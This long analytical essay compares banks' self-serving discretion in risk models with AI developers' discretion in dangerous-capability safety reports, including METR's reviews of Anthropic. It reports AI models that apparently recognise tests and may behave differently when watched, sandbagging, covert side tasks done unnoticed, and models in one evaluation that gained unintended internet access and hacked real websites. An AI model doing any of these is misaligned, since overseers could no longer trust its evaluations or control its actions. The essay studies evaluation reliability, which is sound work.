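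Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected the modelling choices that banks disclosed and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. Each choice might be defensible on its own, so a bank could report low risk without anyone entering a false figure.

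### JPMorgan changes its model

One documented change of method took place at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. In early 2012 its Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default. The bank had set an internal limit on the unit's value at risk (VaR). According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the unit exceeded that limit on four consecutive days in January. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which immediately seemed to halve the figure.

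JPMorgan soon found that the unit had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one. The trades lost $6.2bn that year. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), Senate investigators accused the bank of trying to hide the losses, and criticised its regulator for failing to investigate the trades properly.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), as quoted by Common Dreams (2013), says that traders, risk staff and analysts at the unit often criticized the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. The analysts had concluded that the old model was too conservative. When the unit broke its limits, managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limit.

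A competent analyst might well have agreed with the complaint that the old model overstated the risk, because large banks' VaR models produced far fewer exceptions than they should have in most years, including the period from 2010. The change is hard to defend because of its timing. The unit was over its limit, which gave it more reason to hurry and less time to find that the new model didn't work.

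VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days will be. A bank's loss counts as one exception whether it is slightly more than its VaR or fifty times as much.

### German banks grade their borrowers

Loans are harder to backtest than trades, because defaults are rare and take years to show up. In 2007, following the international Basel II agreement, Germany let banks set the capital for a loan by estimating the borrower's probability of default within a year. Under the older method, most company loans required the same capital however safe the company was.

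Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, which took years. In the meantime, a bank would have some loans under the new method and some under the old, but it estimated default probabilities for both. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, saw that this allowed an unusually clean comparison. A company might borrow from two banks, only one of which used its estimate to set capital. Both banks were estimating the same company's probability of default, so their estimates should have been similar.

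Enron was not exceptional. Across the 45 German banks that adopted a new method of setting required capital from their own risk estimates, estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital than when they did not. For a typical borrower, this lowered the required capital from about 5.9% or 6.1% of an unsecured loan to 5.2%.

The banks' estimates were also too low compared with what happened. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new method into four equal groups:

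| Default probability the bank reported | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the reported probability | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from the reported figure | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7bn of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

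Honest mistakes would explain part of this table. If every bank made random errors in both directions, the loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default would include many whose risk the bank had underestimated, so the first row would look too optimistic even without any bias. But the same errors would make the last row look too pessimistic, so random error alone can't explain why defaults exceeded the banks' estimates in every row, including the last.

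A second innocent explanation is competition. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the true figure is 0.5%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and makes the loan, so only its 0.3% estimate enters the records. This fits the study's finding that banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new method, and that the excess optimism came mainly from loans they made after the reform.

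A bank that believed a borrower was safer should have charged less interest, but loans with lower risk estimates carried higher rates, even for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the real risk and left it out of the estimates that set their capital requirements. This is their most telling evidence, though they had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

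They do not allege fraud, and write that their paper "is not about explicit manipulation". They think banks used the discretion that the rules gave them. For example, a loan officer who doubts a company's management can include that doubt in the estimate or leave it out. A supervisor would find it hard to notice the omission, particularly with hundreds of models to review one at a time.

### Several banks, one loan

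American regulators can compare estimates more directly, because several banks often share one large loan and each must report its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability was from the median estimate for that loan.

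Some banks' estimates were consistently high or low. One bank averaged 25% below the median and another 69% above it. The low estimates tended to come from the banks with the least capital. The gap in estimated default probability between banks with little capital and those with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

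When Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time, its estimates still moved with its capital. A settled tendency for banks with little capital to be more relaxed about risk would not explain this. They also found that the estimates of poorly capitalised banks explained the interest rates on loans less well. As in Germany, the banks seemed to know things about their borrowers that did not reach the regulator. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusion.

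The study acknowledges that its comparison measures disagreement between banks, not accuracy. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan. When two banks report, the median is the midpoint between their estimates, so if one is too cautious, the other will look too optimistic by the same amount. Unlike the German study, this one can't show which bank predicted defaults better.

The two studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was among the safest borrowers, and Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in a low probability saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it among the riskiest, and point out that a bank needs a larger cut there to save the same amount. Both arguments use the same formula. Some of the difference may come from the units used, since a 20% cut is a much bigger change in percentage points when the probability is high. Still, a theory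 that could have explained either result gets less support from each.

### Where the distortion was strongest

Enron was exceptional in its deceit and in how much of its profit depended on that deceit, but it was more ordinary in erring in its own favour. Across these studies, firms that gained from a favourable number tended to report one, although the effect varied greatly in size and many firms showed no sign of it.

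Firms that badly needed a good number distorted their figures more. All 45 German banks estimated default probabilities with their own models, but those with the most capital reversed the pattern and reported more risk than their loans turned out to carry. The banks in the VaR study understated their risk most when they could least afford more capital. The effect of low equity was almost twice as large after a fall in the bank's share price. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. Begley and colleagues observe that the figures were least informative when regulators most needed them.

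Distortion was also greater where outsiders knew less. In the shared American loans, the link between low capital and low estimates was much stronger for private companies than for listed ones, whose accounts and ratings anyone can read. In Germany, the bias was weaker for the few borrowers with an external credit rating. The fund managers who seemed to inflate their valuations were those with few actual sales.

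Giving banks more freedom over their models made their risk estimates less accurate. Some German banks were allowed to estimate only the probability that a loan would default, while others could also estimate how much they would lose if it did. The second group reported lower overall risk on its loans but suffered higher losses. This counts against the idea that rigid rules had prevented honest banks from correcting their models.

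Finally, it mattered who read the numbers and what they could do about them. Private equity investors can refuse to back a manager's next fund, and managers who inflated their valuations did not benefit on average. Bank supervisors may have reasons to be more lenient. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found that when a 2011 European exercise pressed banks to raise their capital ratios, many did so partly by changing the adjustments in the calculation, with no matching increase in equity or reduction in risk. The extent of this differed substantially between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were willing to let their own banks look stronger than they were.

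## Where does a developer's own judgement decide the result of a safety report?

An AI developer makes more choices in reporting on a dangerous capability than a bank makes in reporting its value at risk, and the developer has no year of trading losses to check its result against.

One published judgement shows how many choices there are. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", its name for the higher of its two weapons thresholds. The company said it held this view "with some uncertainty". To get there, it had to decide:

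1. which route to catastrophe to consider
2. which harmless tasks could stand in for the dangerous ones
3. which version of the model to test, and how hard to push it
4. which people to compare it with, and how capable is too capable
5. what to make of results that pointed in different directions
6. how much of all this to publish

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar sequence behind the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies rely on the inference that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if testers can't get it to do well on the stand-in tasks. Developers seldom state this inference, and a poor choice at almost any step can invalidate it.

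### Which threat, and which tasks stand in for it

For CB-2, Anthropic considers one main route to a new weapon, which is a model that replaces rare experts. Its August 2026 risk report covers two other threats, misaligned models and the automation of AI research. Anthropic does not treat hacking as a separate threat in that report, although it rates Mythos 5.1 as better at hacking than any model it had released before. The system card includes hacking tests, but in a different chapter from the tests that Anthropic runs under its safety policy.

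Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but still finds its omission odd. Other developers list different risks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its safety policy tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. An unusually manipulative model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, which has none for that risk.

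A definition can also exclude part of a threat. Anthropic's analysis of misalignment covers eight ways a model might do harm on purpose, and leaves out careless code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that recent failures at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, mostly involved harm that was a side effect of what the model was trying to do. He adds that good answers to the eight listed dangers would reassure us about an unlisted one only if nobody had prepared those answers with the eight in mind. This seems right, but the objection applies to any list, and a developer has to start with one.

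Nobody can responsibly test whether a model can design a new weapon, so testers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. For CB-2, these include the RNA design test that Dyno Therapeutics graded and a test of predicting which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, can still package genetic material. Barnett and Thiergart say such a task is an adequate substitute only if a model that fails it also cannot do the dangerous one. If an attacker could build a weapon without designing RNA, a model that is bad at RNA design might still be a great help.

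They think testers could perhaps meet this condition for human misuse, if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to meet it for an AI acting on its own, which might take a route no person would think of. High scores on stand-in tasks are also ambiguous, because building a weapon takes far more than designing a sequence.

### Four attempts or five

Suppose a developer has chosen a stand-in task and decided that a success rate above 20% would be too dangerous. Its model succeeds on 5% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model's chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

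| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Result against a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | Below |
| 4 | 18.5% | Below |
| 5 | 22.6% | Above |
| 10 | 40.1% | Above |

The model is the same in every row. If the developer allows four attempts, it can report that the model is below the threshold, and if it allows five, it can't.

The right number of attempts to allow depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked and easily try again. In a hundred attempts, the model would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks and scarce materials to check one answer, so one or two attempts may be the fairer test.

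Independence is also an assumption. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, the rate stays at 5% however many attempts it gets. The developer doesn't know the 5% exactly, either. Five successes in 100 attempts give a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 11.3% for the true rate. With five attempts allowed, that becomes roughly 8% to 45%, a range that includes the threshold.

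Testers also choose the prompt, the tools and how much text the model may produce while it works. Readers need these details to interpret a score, and developers sometimes report them incorrectly. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic stated that one test had "a 1M token limit" (a token is a word or part of a word). Six days later it corrected this to "an unlimited token budget".

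The developer's choice of model version also affects the result. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Fable's safeguards against hacking had interfered with tasks that did not involve hacking.

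Both scores are correct. Fable's score shows what the public can get from the model, while Mythos's is closer to what a thief could get by stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic chooses which to test "depending on context" and states its choice. If a developer reported only the lower score as a measure of danger, that score would reflect its safeguards as much as the model itself.

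The 5.1 points come from safeguards, and better prompts or tools could have a larger or smaller effect. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can make a reasonable case that they have elicited as much from a model as an attacker could when they have more to work with, such as a model without safety training that they can also fine-tune. Anthropic's use of a "helpful-only" version in its biology tests follows this logic. For a model that might act on its own, testers would need to find the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no established way for testers to show that they have found it.

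### Compared with whom, and where the line is

A developer often defends a threshold by comparing the model with people. Suppose human novices succeed at the stand-in task in 8% of single attempts. A tester who gives the novices one attempt and the model five would compare 8% with the model's 22.6% and conclude that the model is almost three times as good. If the novices also had five attempts, their success rate would be 34.1%, higher than the model's.

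The result depends just as much on which people the developer compares the model with. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and inferred that the risk from automated research was very low. In September it said Mythos 5.1 was well below its "human researchers and engineers". A model could be better than entry-level researchers but far worse than the staff as a whole, so the two comparisons may lead to different conclusions about the same model.

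Developers also change their thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company concluded that its models may give such people significant uplift, meaning extra ability, but do not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old threshold if its wording were read literally.

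The new wording has some merit, because even a good textbook can significantly help a chemist, and a tester can more easily judge whether a model could take an expert's place. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. He expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it.

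Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, since otherwise it could never risk making them strict. But he thinks it should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to break them. This is sensible, and it means that rewriting a threshold before testing a model is easier to justify than rewriting it after seeing the scores, even if the new wording is the same.

Some rewordings are easy to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic narrowed a promise in its Opus 4.6 system card by inserting "frontier" before "models" in the phrase "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Anthropic said this restored the wording of its original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, which anyone can check by comparing the two documents. Outsiders can't check the reasons for a new weapons threshold this way.

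### When the models outgrow the tests

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed a survey of its staff after two suites of set research tasks, which included time-series forecasting and writing a compiler. Most of these tasks soon became too easy to be informative. As METR noted, the February 2026 verdict on Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

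Such a small survey can't establish much, even about opinion. If 17% of all staff would have answered yes, a random sample of 16 would still answer no unanimously about 5% of the time. The answers also aren't independent evidence about the model, because the respondents work at the same company, probably use the model in similar ways, and could share a mistaken idea of what better tools would achieve. METR (2026) also criticised the survey's framing and the coarseness of its questions.

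Staff opinion still has some value, because researchers who use a model every day will notice weaknesses that no test looks for. Outside evaluators have also run short of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR relied partly on the general trend in AI progress to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

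*Claude Opus 4.6*, one of Mowshowitz's earlier reviews, supports Anthropic's decision to release that model but describes the company's process for making such decisions as "breaking down". A weak process can still give the right answer while models are far from the threshold, but it becomes more worrying as they approach it. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later disputed that assessment.

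Because no test is decisive, the developer has to choose how much weight to give each one. Anthropic tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers, and Mowshowitz quotes scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5, and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. On the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Model 2 was ahead by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A developer could therefore describe Model 2 as a small step or a large one, depending on whether it relied on the index or the substitution test.

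The substitution test also ranks Mythos 5 below Mythos Preview, but METR found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Preview on its 38 tasks. The tests may measure different skills, or some of the gap may be noise. Either way, a developer could defend giving more weight to whichever result it preferred.

Sometimes a developer sets a result aside. In September Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the model had tried to influence only simulated people.

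A reader can check such reasons by asking whether the developer would also have given them for a low score. Saturation is a fair reason to discount only high scores, because a high score on a test that has become too easy is weak evidence of danger, while a low score would still be good evidence of safety. The objection to simulated people should apply to low scores too, because if success with them proves little about real people, so does failure. Anthropic may well apply it evenly, but to confirm this a reader would need an example of a reassuring result that the company discounted for the same reason.

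Developers also save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8 in May, and its July system card shows that it did the same for Claude Opus 5. In September Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

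This is usually reasonable, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. Small differences can also accumulate if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Five successive improvements of 5% make a model 28% better than the one that received the full assessment.

### What reaches the reader

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for the minimum and 0 for none. The table shows three of the nine, with the average over all nine in the last column.

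| Report | Assumptions | Testers' access and resources | How testers were chosen and paid | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 system card | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 model card | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Google, Gemma 2 model card | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Average of all 20 reports | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

No report scored 2 for its assumptions. The low scores in the access and resources category matter most for elicitation, because that category covers the time, computing power and kind of model the testers had. Reports from a single company can also vary considerably, as Google's scores show.

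The grades measure only how much a report discloses. A developer that admitted it had no independent review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues found that reports mention their limitations more often than their assumptions, though usually in general terms. One OpenAI card from 2024 discussed limits on the scope of the company's testing, such as classified information, but no substantial limits of its methods.

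Anthropic's reports have since become much longer. Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts that model's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which named many tests without giving their results. The review also found several such omissions in Anthropic's card. His later review *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones, but concludes that the model is unlikely to pose big new risks.

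These are one reader's impressions, and length is a poor measure of disclosure. A 200-page report can omit the numbers a reader needs to check its verdict. In the worked example, those numbers are the success rate on single attempts, the number of attempts, and the threshold, which would all fit in one sentence.

### When the model recognises the test

Auditing a gas contract doesn't change its value, but testing an AI model can change the result, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better in a test of conduct than it would in ordinary use.

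Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in its automated audits, which place a model in many invented situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the shares of transcripts that reached this score are:

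- 32% for Claude Opus 5
- 35% for Mythos 5.1
- 36% for Opus 5.5
- 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026

Cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure how well the model recognises tests, but criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the other results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its audit transcripts, but never in the 43% where awareness of the test shapes its choices. It then misbehaves in 1.75% of the rest. If the rest resemble ordinary use, the audit understates the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.75, which might be tolerable. But if the model recognises tests in exactly the situations where it would otherwise do the most harm, the audit may reveal almost nothing about how it would behave in them.

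Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the company also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its August risk report lists as one of its limitations that awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

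The main argument in that report's misalignment chapter begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for this first claim comes from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise those tests, though he is somewhat reassured by the evidence from models' internal states.

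To reduce this problem, developers can train a model on tasks like those in a dangerous-capability test. If it still fails, inability is a more likely explanation than reluctance. They can also run pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test, and publish the difference in behaviour. This would give the estimate that Cheema asks for, if the model mistakes the more realistic scenario for real use.

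### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For an existing model, the three assumptions they name are that the developer has considered all relevant threats, that its stand-in tasks are valid, and that it adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

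Predictions about future models rely more on the developer's judgement. For example, a developer may plan to stop when a model shows a milder ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one. This plan assumes that the milder ability will come first and that the gap will be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to justify either assumption at present.

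They would also have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Since they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, the full proposal would probably stop much of the work on advanced models. Someone who opposes that outcome could still support the list.

The more modest version has the same weakness as the accounting rule on disclosing level 3 inputs, because a published assumption may still be wrong. Developers could make the list more useful by stating how far each assumption would have to change to reverse the verdict. In the worked example, the developer would publish "below 20% with up to four attempts, above it with five or more". Anyone who knows how many attempts a real attacker would get could then check whether the verdict holds.

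In 2025 a critic of Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models asked whether a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model would have published much the same card. Anthropic staff who had worked on the card replied that they had not intended its alignment assessment as a safety case. They also thought that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point while they were testing earlier versions.

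A safety report is informative to the extent that it would have come out differently for a dangerous model, however many tests it contains. Suppose a reader believes there is a 10% chance that a model poses a high risk, and the developer then reports that the risk is low. If the developer would report low risk for 95% of low-risk models and 80% of high-risk ones, the reader's estimate should fall only to 8.6%. If it would report low risk for just 10% of high-risk models, the estimate should fall to 1.2%.

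Anthropic has changed its conclusions at least once, when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August. But the change followed incidents it had missed at the time. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of its evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This makes it harder to trust the argument that "we would have noticed".

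### Discretion, error and manipulation

Suppose three developers each publish an attack success rate of 18.5% within four attempts. The first chose four before testing because it judged that a real attacker would get about that many. The second meant to allow ten, but a software fault stopped the test after four. The third allowed ten, saw a rate of 40.1%, and published only the result for four. The first case is discretion, the second is honest error and the third is manipulation, but nobody could tell which had occurred from the published figure alone.

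A dated test plan in the developers' records would show whether the developers chose four attempts before they had the result. A complete log of test runs would reveal the six missing attempts, much as El Paso's trading records exposed its invented deals. Even without a plan, the timing of a change matters. JPMorgan's change of risk model looked bad because the unit had just exceeded its limit, and a reworded threshold would look similarly bad if a model had just exceeded the old one.

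Corrections are another clue, since honest errors should favour the developer about as often as they hurt it. When Anthropic edited its Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, it also lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. A change that small shows little except that someone was checking, but an outsider could collect several years of corrections from many developers and count how many of the errors had favoured the developer. The count would miss any error that nobody had found or admitted.

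Voluntary disclosure of embarrassing facts is some evidence against manipulation. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing much in August that it did not have to, such as a case in which AI agents had unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources. This moderately improved his view of the company, presuming that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". By November he was less charitable, and he titled a section on automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (Mowshowitz, 2026).

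To support that charge, a critic would have to show that the company believed one thing and published another. Behn and colleagues inferred this about German banks from the interest rates the banks charged. A developer's budget might provide similar evidence. If a company told the public that AI was speeding up its research only modestly, but planned its hiring and computing around a much larger gain, the plans would be better evidence of what it believed. Extra caution could be harder to interpret, because a developer that guards a model more strictly than its verdict requires may privately doubt the verdict or may simply want a margin for error.

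## What have outside reviewers found when they checked developers' estimates?

In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research in two risk reports. Both times it accepted the company's risk rating but objected to how Anthropic had supported or described the estimates behind it. Later that year, METR made its own measurement of the pace of Anthropic's research. No other developer's risk estimates have had such a well-documented outside check.

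### A survey of 16 people

In February Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", relying mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, shows that the survey's key question could not by itself support that rating, however many people answered it. The question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while putting the chance at 40%.

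Five of the 16 survey participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the survey had produced 15 noes and one missing answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true.

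The follow-up seems a bigger problem than the miscount. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate but not raise it. Some of the other eleven might have misread the question too, but nobody checked. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also noticed that Anthropic had introduced the survey as a main input on "ruling out" a higher risk level, and had asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

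METR objected to both the evidence and the argument. It pointed out that AI that could not do a researcher's whole job might still greatly speed up progress, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR accepted Anthropic's rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because in the months since the model's release nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of science. If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. Its review therefore confirms the rating but not the method Anthropic used to reach it. The review also came late, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

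METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took into account corrections Anthropic planned to make. Only the first lists the missing answer as a significant issue. If METR had published only the second, its list of issues would have made it look as if Anthropic had presented the evidence correctly from the start.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The company acknowledged in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold.

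METR also read a private version, which expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one measure, meant to show a change in pace early, implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

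The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is fairly precise for this kind of measurement, there is a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" is still a poor description of something so uncertain.

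METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, however, that according to METR, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then. METR's complaint was that Anthropic had left its doubts out of the public version.

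Arthur Andersen did something similar when it changed "extreme" to "significant" on the slide that Enron's audit committee saw. In both cases the milder word was defensible but removed the warning. However, Anthropic gave its franker version to an outside reviewer, who told the public about the difference, while Andersen's draft became public only after Enron had collapsed.

### Two things that can double

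Under Anthropic's policy, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate, which "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Someone who read in August that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two could easily have missed the distinction.

Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output. Coding is only part of the job, but in a common formula for combining inputs, eight times as much code doubles total output if coding counts for just a third of it, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagreed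 with the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the researchers' speed. Cotra also works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If each normally supplies half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
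2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't changed, improving methods *n* times as fast takes *n*² times as much labour. Cotra allows for *n* between two and three, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

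Each step relies on a simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the company's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and running more experiments in the same time may not produce anything useful.

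### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR set out to measure the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they also held about fifteen interviews with employees, and that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

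Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence they could publish came mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It supports a wide range of answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
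| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports METR's view that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader who relied only on the main interval would have ruled out some of the slower rates without good reason.

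The calculated speed-up depends as much on the earlier rate as on the current one. If a score rises by 19 points in a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 10 points but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 13.6. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure that includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

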